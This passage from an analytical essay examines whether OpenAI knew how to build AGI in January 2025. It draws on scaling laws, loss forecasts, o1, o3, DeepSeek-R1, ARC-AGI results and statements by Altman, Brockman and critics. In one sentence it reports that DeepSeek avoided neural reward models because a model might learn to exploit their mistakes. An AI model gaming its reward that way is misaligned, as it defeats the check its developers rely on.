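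These forecasts are much better evidence of know-how than anything Newell and Simon had in 1957. They were numerical, OpenAI made them before the results existed, and they could have been wrong. But OpenAI recorded them privately and published them afterwards, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also made forecasts that failed. Outsiders also cannot repeat the exercise, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, computing power and training data.

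Meta later made a similar forecast for a model anyone could download. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes predicting the largest model's score on a science test from runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was only slightly too low, so more than one company can make such predictions.

### Why loss does not settle what a model can do

A small, steady improvement in loss can lead to a sudden change in useful ability. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparently sudden abilities arise this way and look gradual when researchers use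 a measure that gives partial credit.

That argument is encouraging for forecasters, but Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024) later explained why scores remain hard to predict even on simple multiple-choice tests. A model's loss depends only on the probability it gives the correct answer, while its score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. For example, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and the nearest rival 0.05, and so answer correctly. A larger model might give the correct answer 0.20 and the rival 0.25. Its loss would be lower, at 1.61 instead of 2.30, but it would get the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict the probability of each wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found, across five families of models and twelve tests, that each step in converting probabilities into scores weakened the relationship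 with computing power.

Researchers at Apple reported better results in late 2025 by fitting the logarithm of accuracy directly to computing power, much as OpenAI had done for HumanEval. Earlier methods had usually predicted the loss first and then converted it into a test score, so errors in the first stage added to errors in the second. With a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, a simple curve predicted scores on several popular tests well. The researchers checked this on models of up to 17 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

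The two findings are compatible. The effects of individual wrong answers partly cancel when averaged over many questions, so a well-chosen formula can forecast a total score even though nobody could forecast it question by question. Both findings concern tests that already exist and that small models can partly do. A developer forecasting AGI has no such test for much of what people do at work, such as running a project for a year.

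### Reasoning training and o1

Scaling laws describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that it had also given large-scale reasoning training. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good results, to teach it to work through a long chain of thought before it answers.

*Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, reported results on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary school pupils. o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, solved 12%. OpenAI also showed that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem.

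OpenAI disclosed little about how it got o1's results. Its graphs had no numbers on the axes for computing power, and it did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the model's weights (its parameters). It showed users a summary of each chain of thought and hid the original. Outsiders could test o1, just as witnesses could watch the Wrights fly, but they couldn't tell whether the results depended on a general method or on something specific to OpenAI. Less than four months later, Altman wrote that the company knew how to build AGI.

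### DeepSeek-R1 as a replication

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model called R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experiment called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took its existing base model, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code.
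2. The program gives each attempt a reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning in the right format.
3. The training code subtracts the average reward of the group from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.
4. It then changes the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

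If the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each of the others scores about −0.6. If all four attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds by itself.

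During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of good reasoning at this stage, but its answers became longer and it began to go back and check its steps. Its answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added training on a few thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning, and further rounds of training afterwards. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December, but it scored a few points lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions.

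A rival matched much of o1's performance within about four months and described its method. This is good evidence that reasoning training is a method other developers can follow.

If DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models, its replication was less independent than it looks. OpenAI said it had signs that this happened. In a peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that the web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. These answers may have helped, but they don't easily explain the whole rise from 15.6% to 71%, because the base model had already been trained on them when it scored 15.6%.

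Work by other teams is better evidence, and it shows how much a paper can leave out. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, report in *DAPO* that a smaller base model scored only 30 on the AIME when they first trained it with DeepSeek's published algorithm. DeepSeek had reached 47 with the same base model. After changing several details of the algorithm and the training data, the team reached 50 and published its code and data. These details are the kind of tacit knowledge that Polanyi described, but the team recovered them by experiment and wrote them down for others.

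Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but that base models solved more problems when given a very large number of attempts. This suggests that training had made the models reliable at finding solutions already within their range. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) reports that a model trained for longer solved some tasks on which the base model had failed every attempt. Both studies used fairly small models, so neither settles the question for the largest ones.

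How DeepSeek rewarded its model matters more for a claim about AGI than this dispute does. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek used programs to check answers rather than another neural network, because the model might learn to exploit that network's mistakes. Competition problems have known answers, but a business strategy or a new line of research may take years to prove right or wrong. A developer that expects reasoning training to lead to AGI needs evidence that gains on checkable problems extend to such work, or a way to reward that work directly.

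### OpenAI's record of loss since GPT-3.5

For years, leading developers published test scores for their models but seldom the losses. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released figures going back to GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they could better understand and monitor their systems.

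Pachocki describes AI development as training a model to predict text and then drawing out abilities it already has. On OpenAI's current test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

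*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. It uses published pretraining loss figures for 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

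In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining is still improving. The figures also give some support to people who thought pretraining had stalled in 2024 and 2025. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

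OpenAI attributes the recent acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to AI doing research. A pseudonymous writer, gw (2026), gives a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform*, based on public information. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research to larger training runs. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

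If it is right, it shows a limit of scaling laws. A scaling law relates loss to computing power and text for a fixed method of training. Developers can't use it to predict when their engineers will get a larger run to work, or what they will discover in the meantime. Someone who had extended OpenAI's yearly trend from 2025 would have badly underestimated 2026.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI published the loss against each model's release date. To check whether its models follow a scaling law, outsiders would also need to know how many parameters each model has and how much computing power and text were used to train it. They can't repeat the loss measurements either, because OpenAI keeps the test code private and does not release the weights of most of its models. By comparison, anyone can download R1 and measure its loss on any text.

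According to thezvi, OpenAI let Microsoft test its own MAI-2 Base model on the private code, and the model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The comparison was possible because MAI-2 Base divides text into tokens in the same way as OpenAI's model. The result shows that another company can use the measure, but it does not confirm OpenAI's own figures.

Loss per token can mislead when models divide text differently. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-byte file into 300 tokens with a loss of 0.90 each, for a total of 270. Another divides it into 270 longer tokens with a loss of 0.95 each, for a total of 256.5. The second model predicts the file better even though its loss per token is higher. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring bits per byte in future, which removes this problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o also divides text differently from GPT-4. If OpenAI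 did not correct for that, the graph may understate the progress between those two models.

The choice of test text matters too. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else. Because their models had learned from different data, Patel and Han avoided comparing them by their loss on a fixed set of text. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. According to thezvi, OpenAI also admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement.

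### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of ability afterwards.

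*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The index in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

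GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, which had reasoning training, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so pretraining clearly helped, but GPT-4.5 still scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

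Pachocki had already acknowledged the problem, writing that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. His claim that abilities are "largely described by this one metric" is therefore too strong. It fits the larger jumps in his account better than the years from 2023 to 2025, when OpenAI's models improved enormously while their loss barely changed.

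Others questioned what a low loss means even for the base model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model can predict a common mistake very well. thezvi points out that almost everything else about the models was improving as losses fell, so the jump in mathematical ability at a loss of 0.76 may have had other causes.

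### From the next model's loss to AGI

Pachocki himself says that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Yudkowsky, in a response that thezvi quotes, put it more bluntly: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss in advance, but it matched abilities to losses only after it had built the models. The list of loss levels and abilities that includes GPT-4 was drawn up more than three years later.

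Developers can predict the next model's loss, and lower losses have brought new abilities, but it does not follow that a model with a low enough loss will be AGI. That would require some level of loss at which a model, after whatever further training it receives, meets a stated definition of AGI. The level must also be above the floor below which loss cannot fall, and within reach of the text and computing power that developers can obtain.

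Nobody has shown that such a level exists. The theory at Los Alamos connected the size of a uranium sphere to an explosion, but the Hoffmann formula does not similarly connect loss to ability. A developer can use it to calculate that a much larger Chinchilla would have a loss of 1.81, or 1.89 with the corrected constants, but cannot tell from either number whether the model could do an accountant's job.

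Pachocki says that OpenAI does not know how much of its test code is inherently unpredictable, and that as models approach this floor, smaller falls in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence. That may be true, but it makes the argument harder to test. If a large fall in loss counts as progress and a small one may count as even greater progress, the loss record alone could hardly be evidence against the argument.

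Loss may not reflect some abilities, such as long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Developers measure loss with the model's parameters fixed, so a model could predict code extremely well and still learn nothing lasting from a month in a job. A different method might solve that problem, and some researchers think one will be necessary because scaling cannot suffice, but a falling loss curve is not evidence that anyone has solved it.

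Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI could turn this into a prediction like the one it made for GPT-4 if, before training a model that reaches those losses, it published a list of tasks that the model should be able to do and its predecessors cannot.

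## Sam Altman's claim of January 2025

Altman published *Reflections* on 5 January 2025, sixteen days after OpenAI previewed o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1. By then the company could forecast a model's loss and had found that reasoning training greatly improved results in mathematics. Altman's claim went well beyond both achievements. He made it in one sentence, without an argument, in an essay mostly about ChatGPT's success, his brief dismissal by OpenAI's board and the people who helped him return.

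### What the sentence commits him to

Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident", which implies it had not been before. In late 2024 he had told the start-up investor Y Combinator that OpenAI might run into an unexpected obstacle or "be missing something", according to the transcript on VoiceTube. He also said that researchers still did not understand all the details of deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

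Taken literally, Altman's sentence is about OpenAI's confidence, so it could be sincere and accurate even if the company did not know how to build AGI. Most readers took him to be claiming that OpenAI did know how, and that is the claim worth testing.

The phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" refers to an unstated definition. The obvious candidate is the one in OpenAI's charter, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Time illustrated this definition with a system that could manage a complex coding project. But VentureBeat (2025) quoted another OpenAI definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Five weeks after *Reflections*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" in *Three Observations* (2025), using it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields".

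The February wording is easier to satisfy than the charter's definition, because "many fields" could be far fewer than most paid work, and matching people is easier than outperforming them. Altman also described a future software agent that could handle tasks of up to a couple of days but would need "lots of human supervision and direction", so it would hardly be highly autonomous. Sun (2025) reports in *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance* that by August Altman was telling CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". The charter's definition is the fairest test of the January claim, because OpenAI had used it for years. It is vague, but a system that needed constant supervision would clearly fail it.

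Altman admitted in the same essay that there was "still so much we don't know, and it's still so early". He also wrote that AI development had taken many twists and turns "and we expect more in the future". People who have a complete, tested design don't usually expect many more twists. Some of his other admissions concern the company more than the technology, such as "even now, we only sort of know", which refers to what OpenAI will eventually become.

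### A recipe, a direction or a message

Altman may have meant that OpenAI already had a complete method for building AGI and lacked only chips, money and time. That claim would be false if even one necessary invention were still missing.

He may instead have meant that OpenAI had found the right approach and that only engineering remained. The company would train larger models on text, give them more reasoning training and fix problems as they appeared. This claim allows for unsolved problems, but only of the kind that bridge builders routinely solve on site. It would be false if AGI needed an idea as new as Ulam and Teller's 1951 design for the hydrogen bomb.

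He may also have been writing for investors and recruits. In *Reflections* he mentions OpenAI's need for "a crazy amount of capital". He also knew from experience that such statements could attract recruits. In the Y Combinator interview, he recalled that naming AGI as the goal, when respectable researchers avoided the word, had immediately caught the attention of talented young people and of Ilya Sutskever, who became one of OpenAI's founders.

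But Altman could have had a commercial motive and still been telling the truth. His claim should be judged by whether he had grounds for what investors would understand it to mean. Someone who invests in OpenAI believing that it knows a method has been misled if its leaders are only confident that they will find one.

At least one of Altman's employees seems to have shared his confidence. VentureBeat reports that Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on 3 January that he missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". He may have been joking, but the remark makes it less likely that Altman invented the claim for investors.

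The engineering interpretation fits the essay best, because it allows for both Altman's confidence and the twists he expected. It is also the hardest to check. He did not list the remaining problems, so nobody could judge whether any required an invention.

### What o3 scored, and what it cost

The most striking public evidence was o3's performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most of the puzzles are easy for people, but language models had done badly on them for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results of the organisation's test of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. The table compares these results with scores from ARC Prize's 2024 leaderboard and with scores for the version of o3 that OpenAI released four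 months later, taken from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% |
| o1-preview | 18% |
| Best other entry of 2024, by Jeremy Berman | 53.6% |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released o3, low reasoning setting | 41% |
| Released o3, medium reasoning setting | 53% |

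The two preview runs used 33.5 million and 5.7 billion tokens. Dividing by the number of puzzles and attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt for both, so the extra computing power went into more attempts, not longer ones. Using about 172 times as much computation roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

*OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) noted the costs that ARC Prize published that day. The cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. OpenAI had not disclosed the price of the other setting, which used 172 times the computation and at the same rate would cost almost $2,900 a puzzle. ARC Prize later used the prices of a released model to estimate that the two settings cost $27 and $4,560 a puzzle on its unpublished set. It had paid people about $5 a puzzle. High costs do not count against know-how, since a developer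 may know how to do something it can't yet do cheaply, and ARC Prize expected costs to fall quickly.

The model's training is a better reason for caution. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles and gave no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much of the score came from it. The released o3 scored lower, but it was a different model, was not trained directly on the puzzles and used less computing power for each answer. Its scores therefore do not show which of these changes mattered most.

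François Chollet, who created the test and wrote ARC Prize's analysis, called o3 a genuine breakthrough and thought that nobody could have obtained its results by making GPT-4 bigger. But he concluded that "further progress is about new ideas". He did not consider o3 to be AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Based on early tests, he thought it might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test. In April, neither of the settings in the table scored above 3% on that version.

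OpenAI had therefore shown that it could find a new method and make it work within months. This is a good reason to trust the company with the next problem, but weak evidence that it needed no more new methods to build AGI. The expert who praised o3 most warmly thought that more would be needed.

### What only OpenAI could see

Altman and his colleagues had evidence that outsiders lacked. They knew how much computing power was behind the graphs of o1's progress, how unreleased models were performing and which experiments had failed. In a Bloomberg interview before the o3 announcement, Altman had already said that AGI would probably arrive during the coming presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

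The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen guessed that OpenAI's staff were so optimistic because they had watched scores climb from GPT-4o to o3 and beyond. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, describes how Branwen's post fed rumours of a secret breakthrough at the company. The guess was reasonable, but Branwen was judging the evidence by the mood of the people who had it. The same approach at Los Alamos in 1949 would have made Teller's Super look promising, though that hydrogen bomb design later proved unworkable.

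Some of the private evidence was probably discouraging. Nolan mentions reports that OpenAI and other developers were struggling to improve their largest models. Losses that OpenAI published much later fit those reports, since its pretraining loss barely changed between 2023 and 2025. So in January 2025, insiders could see reasoning training advancing quickly while pretraining, the other main part of the method, seemed stuck. They may have had good reason to think they would fix the problem, but Altman did not mention it.

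### The request for lower expectations

On 20 January Altman wrote on X that hype about OpenAI was out of control. He said "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," and asked people to cut their expectations by a factor of 100, a number he presumably meant as a joke. In *Reflections* he had claimed only that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, so the post does not contradict it. But the rumours he was correcting had spread partly because he and his staff had been hinting at great progress.

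Noam Brown, a leading researcher on OpenAI's reasoning models, had posted a more informative correction three days earlier. He saw good reasons for optimism about further progress but said that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". If OpenAI had to solve any of those problems to build AGI, it did not yet have a complete method. Brown did not say which problems he meant, and he was responding to talk of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), so he may have had more distant problems in mind.

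On the same day as Altman's post, DeepSeek released R1, which let outsiders examine a rival's version of one important part of OpenAI's method. They still could not check whether that method would lead to AGI, because Altman had not published the reasoning behind his claim.

### Did agents join the workforce in 2025?

In his next sentence, Altman wrote that OpenAI believed the world "may see" AI agents "join the workforce" for the first time in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little help. A generous judge could call the prediction correct whatever happened, because "may" allows for no agents appearing and "companies" could mean two firms or most of the economy.

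In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the year had already "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". He gave programming as his example and added that some scientists said they were two or three times more productive than before AI. However, people are poor judges of their own productivity, and a scientist who works faster does not necessarily change what a company produces.

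Altman later spoke as if the larger change had not yet happened. In February 2026 he told students at TreeHacks, a programming competition at Stanford, that companies would begin "hiring AI coworkers" within two years, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). Aguilera Briones had not found enough evidence that AI had replaced labour, but agents could also raise output by working alongside people rather than replacing them.

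Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a more favourable account in spring 2026. R&D World quotes him as saying that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. He also described an engineer whose AI system used to fail at difficult systems work but could now build, measure and improve a program from a design document. If his figures are roughly right, agents changed programming a great deal, but he did not explain how they were measured.

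Agents have therefore started to do real work in programming, as Altman predicted, but his prediction about companies' output remains unproven. A good test would compare the finished products or sales of firms that adopted agents early with those of similar firms that did not. The amount of code written would be a poor measure, since a company can write twice as much code without selling more software.

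Even a clear failure of Altman's forecast would be weak evidence about whether OpenAI knew how to build AGI, because managers, lawyers and customers all affect how quickly companies adopt a tool. It would be stronger evidence about how well Altman judges how soon an impressive model becomes a useful worker.

### What GPT-5 lacked

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. At a press briefing, Altman called it "generally intelligent", but said that by most people's definition of AGI "we're still missing something quite important, or many things quite important", according to Windows Central. One of them was the ability to keep learning from what it encountered in use. IEEE Spectrum and Semafor also reported that he did not consider GPT-5 to be AGI, although he told reporters it was a significant step towards AGI.

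This later statement is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI already had a complete method for building AGI. Seven months after *Reflections*, the company's best model lacked an ability that Altman associated with AGI, and he did not say that OpenAI knew how to supply it. Altman was not alone in seeing this gap, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same model no points for long-term memory storage.

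One possible defense of the January claim is that OpenAI may have had a method for continuous learning that was too expensive or unreliable to put in a product, much as the o3 preview used more computing power than OpenAI could offer customers. But Altman did not say this, even though it would have been an easy way to reassure people.

The other reply is that the definition in OpenAI's charter does not require continuous learning. A system might do most jobs well by writing notes to itself and rereading them, without changing its parameters. In August, Altman was speaking about how "most of us" define AGI, and that definition may be more demanding than the charter's. This reply is plausible, but it depends on whether notes are good enough. An accountant who had to relearn her clients' affairs from a notebook every morning could do some of her job well but would probably do the rest badly.

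In other writing that year, Altman described a path that was not yet fully known. In June he wrote that most of the path ahead was "now lit" and that "the dark areas are receding fast". He was writing about superintelligence, so the dark areas may have lain beyond AGI. In September he praised Pachocki and his colleague Szymon Sidor for "significant progress exploring new paradigms". In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), published that December, he said he had never been more optimistic about the company's research roadmap, but also that "it now looks like we have a shot to succeed at our mission". That mission includes making AGI benefit everyone, which is harder than building it, but "a shot" still expresses much less confidence than his January claim about knowing how to build AGI.

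### Another architecture as important as the transformer

When asked at TreeHacks which area of AI research people were underrating, Altman also said he would bet that "there is another new architecture to find" that would be as large an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a limited memory of it. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones.

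In March 2026, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, called this a significant retreat from the claim of January 2025. He quoted that claim as "We now know how to build AGI as it's usually understood", which leaves out the word "confident" and makes it sound stronger than it was.

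Altman had not said that AGI needed the new architecture. In the same talk he said that anyone who was then a sophomore would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", which means by about 2028. His January 2025 claim is compatible with his prediction of a new architecture if AGI is possible with transformers and the new design would make it cheaper or better.

They would also be compatible if Altman was counting on someone to find the architecture before 2028. In that case, the January claim would have been false if it meant that a recipe was already known. His remark does not show which of these possibilities is correct, and he did not say what would happen if nobody found a new design.

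### Brockman's certainty and Altman's defence of scaling

Brockman made the strongest of these statements in spring 2026, a few months before he said that he thought AGI had arrived. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that "it is going to go to AGI". He was explaining that OpenAI had stopped working on video generation as a product because its video models belonged to a different branch of technology and the company lacked the computing power to pursue both. By "text models" he meant the whole GPT series, including versions that handle speech and images with the same basic architecture.

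The interview also gives reason to doubt that the question was settled. Asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on this branch, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" and said that developers have to make a bet. He still expected to "do the further science and research". His main example of success was a physics problem that OpenAI's model solved in 12 hours, after a physicist had been working on it for some time. The result is impressive, but solving one hard problem does not show that the same method will cover most human work, as early AI researchers discovered.

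R&D World reports that Brockman also told Kantrowitz he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. He expected the finished system to be uneven, but able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. He didn't explain what the percentage measured. If the remaining 20 to 30% is an ability that nobody knows how to build, it could take longer than all the work so far.

In mid-2026 Altman returned to Stanford and defended scaling. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he said that betting against it "feels quite misguided". He argued that language models could discover new knowledge, citing an OpenAI model's recent disproof of a mathematical conjecture that capable people had long failed to resolve. But he conceded that the models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that require good judgement.

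His February bet on a new architecture does not conflict with this defence, since a developer can expect gains from larger models and also look for a better design. The concession matters more for the January claim. Running a department or leading a research programme takes months and constant judgement, and such work makes up a large share of economically valuable work. A system that is much worse than people at it is unlikely to meet the charter's definition. OpenAI may have known how to fix that weakness through training, but Altman did not say so in the remarks that The Decoder quotes.

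The claim of a finished recipe therefore conflicts with what Altman said about GPT-5, unless continuous learning turns out to be unnecessary. The claim that only engineering remained is consistent with all of these statements, but that does little to support it. OpenAI's leaders never said which problems counted as engineering, so no newly discovered problem could count against the claim.

### Marcus's objection and a reply

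Marcus argues more broadly that developers have mistaken a trend for a law. He compares scaling laws to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and points out that Moore's law eventually stopped holding. He also thinks that language models break down on problems unlike those in their training data, and that people in the field have promised for 25 years to fix this with a little more data. R&D World quotes him as saying that Altman had spent three years building up GPT-5 and that "when it came out, it was just okay". After GPT-5's release, Marcus accused Altman in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI* of scaling back "insane expectations" that Altman himself had raised.

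The best reply is that OpenAI was no longer relying on scaling alone by January 2025. Altman opened *Reflections* by saying that the company had moved to "the next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning". Showing that bigger versions of GPT-4 would not become AGI does not refute his claim, because OpenAI had added reinforcement learning to its method. Chollet, who also doubted that scaling was enough, accepted that o3 was different in kind from the earlier GPT models.

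Marcus's comparison with Moore's law also gives his argument only limited support. Chips became millions of times more powerful before the trend slowed, and scaling would only need to continue until AGI arrives. The analysis for METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in about March 2026, which weakens Marcus's claim that month that the case for scaling was "steadily crumbling".

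Marcus has a stronger case when he criticizes Altman's reasons. When a chief executive says his company knows how to build something that has never existed, critics can fairly ask which problems remain and why each one is routine. Altman explained neither. His supporters can point to his record, since OpenAI pursued scaling when, as he recalls, eminent researchers thought it foolish, and it succeeded. That record is a good reason to take his opinions seriously, but it is a poor substitute for an argument. The earlier success depended on a trend continuing, whereas Altman's new claim was that continuing it would be enough to build AGI.

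### If a later system counts as AGI

If OpenAI builds a system that everyone accepts as AGI, that alone would be only moderate evidence that Altman knew in January 2025 how to build it, though many people would say he had been right.

If OpenAI builds AGI, that would be weak evidence that it knew how in January 2025, because a capable company with plenty of money has a good chance of finding what it lacks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer in January 2025 gave OpenAI a 20% chance of having a recipe. With one, the company would have an 80% chance of building AGI by some later date. Without one, it would still have a 40% chance, because it might find the missing piece in time. If OpenAI succeeds, the probability that it had a recipe rises from 20% to 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4), or 33%.

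Documents from the time would be much better evidence. If OpenAI had a plan in January 2025 that listed the remaining problems, the proposed solutions and the results expected along the way, outsiders could compare it with what happened. Some of those predictions would need to be ones that a sceptic would have rejected. OpenAI would also have to release the plans that failed, since a company that explores ten routes can always find a memo recommending the one that worked.

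The comparison also requires a clear description of the route. In the Y Combinator interview, Altman recalled that around the time OpenAI started, its founders wrote on a flip chart that they should "do a big unsupervised model and then solve RL". (Unsupervised learning includes learning to predict text, and RL is reinforcement learning.) This is a fair summary of how the company built o1 almost nine years later. If a description this general were enough, OpenAI would already have known how to build AGI in 2016. But although the direction was excellent, the team didn't yet know what steps to take. Altman also remembers about ten people meeting in Brockman's apartment in the first days of that year and asking one another what to do next.

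Described that broadly, the method OpenAI used to build its later models was one it already had in January 2025. Brockman described the company's work in 2026 as a continuation of the GPT reasoning series, and its models still learn to predict text before they receive reinforcement learning. It is less clear how much of the detail OpenAI already knew. Brockman said that a new pretraining run, code-named Spud, contained "maybe two years' worth of research". If those two years ended in spring 2026, they began in spring 2024, so some of the research was already under way when Altman wrote his essay, but more than half of the period came afterwards.

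New research does not automatically count against the January claim. Some discoveries only save computing power. If a new method needs a twentieth of the computation, the old one could still have reached the same result, so OpenAI already had a recipe, though an inefficient one. (A method that needs more computation than the world could ever supply, such as Hutter's AIXItl, does not count as a recipe.) Other discoveries provide an ability that the old method would not produce at any scale. If AGI depended on one of those, OpenAI did not know how to build it in January 2025.

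OpenAI could investigate the difference by training small models with only the methods it had in January 2025, increasing their size, and checking whether they approach the newer models or level off. Continuous learning would be a good ability to test because Altman named it as missing. If the models built with older methods keep improving at it as they grow, his confidence had a sound basis that he chose not to publish. If they level off, and the eventual AGI depends on a technique from 2026 or later, Altman was in the same position in January 2025 as Teller was in 1949.

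## Rival roadmaps: LeCun, Sutskever, Silver and Sutton

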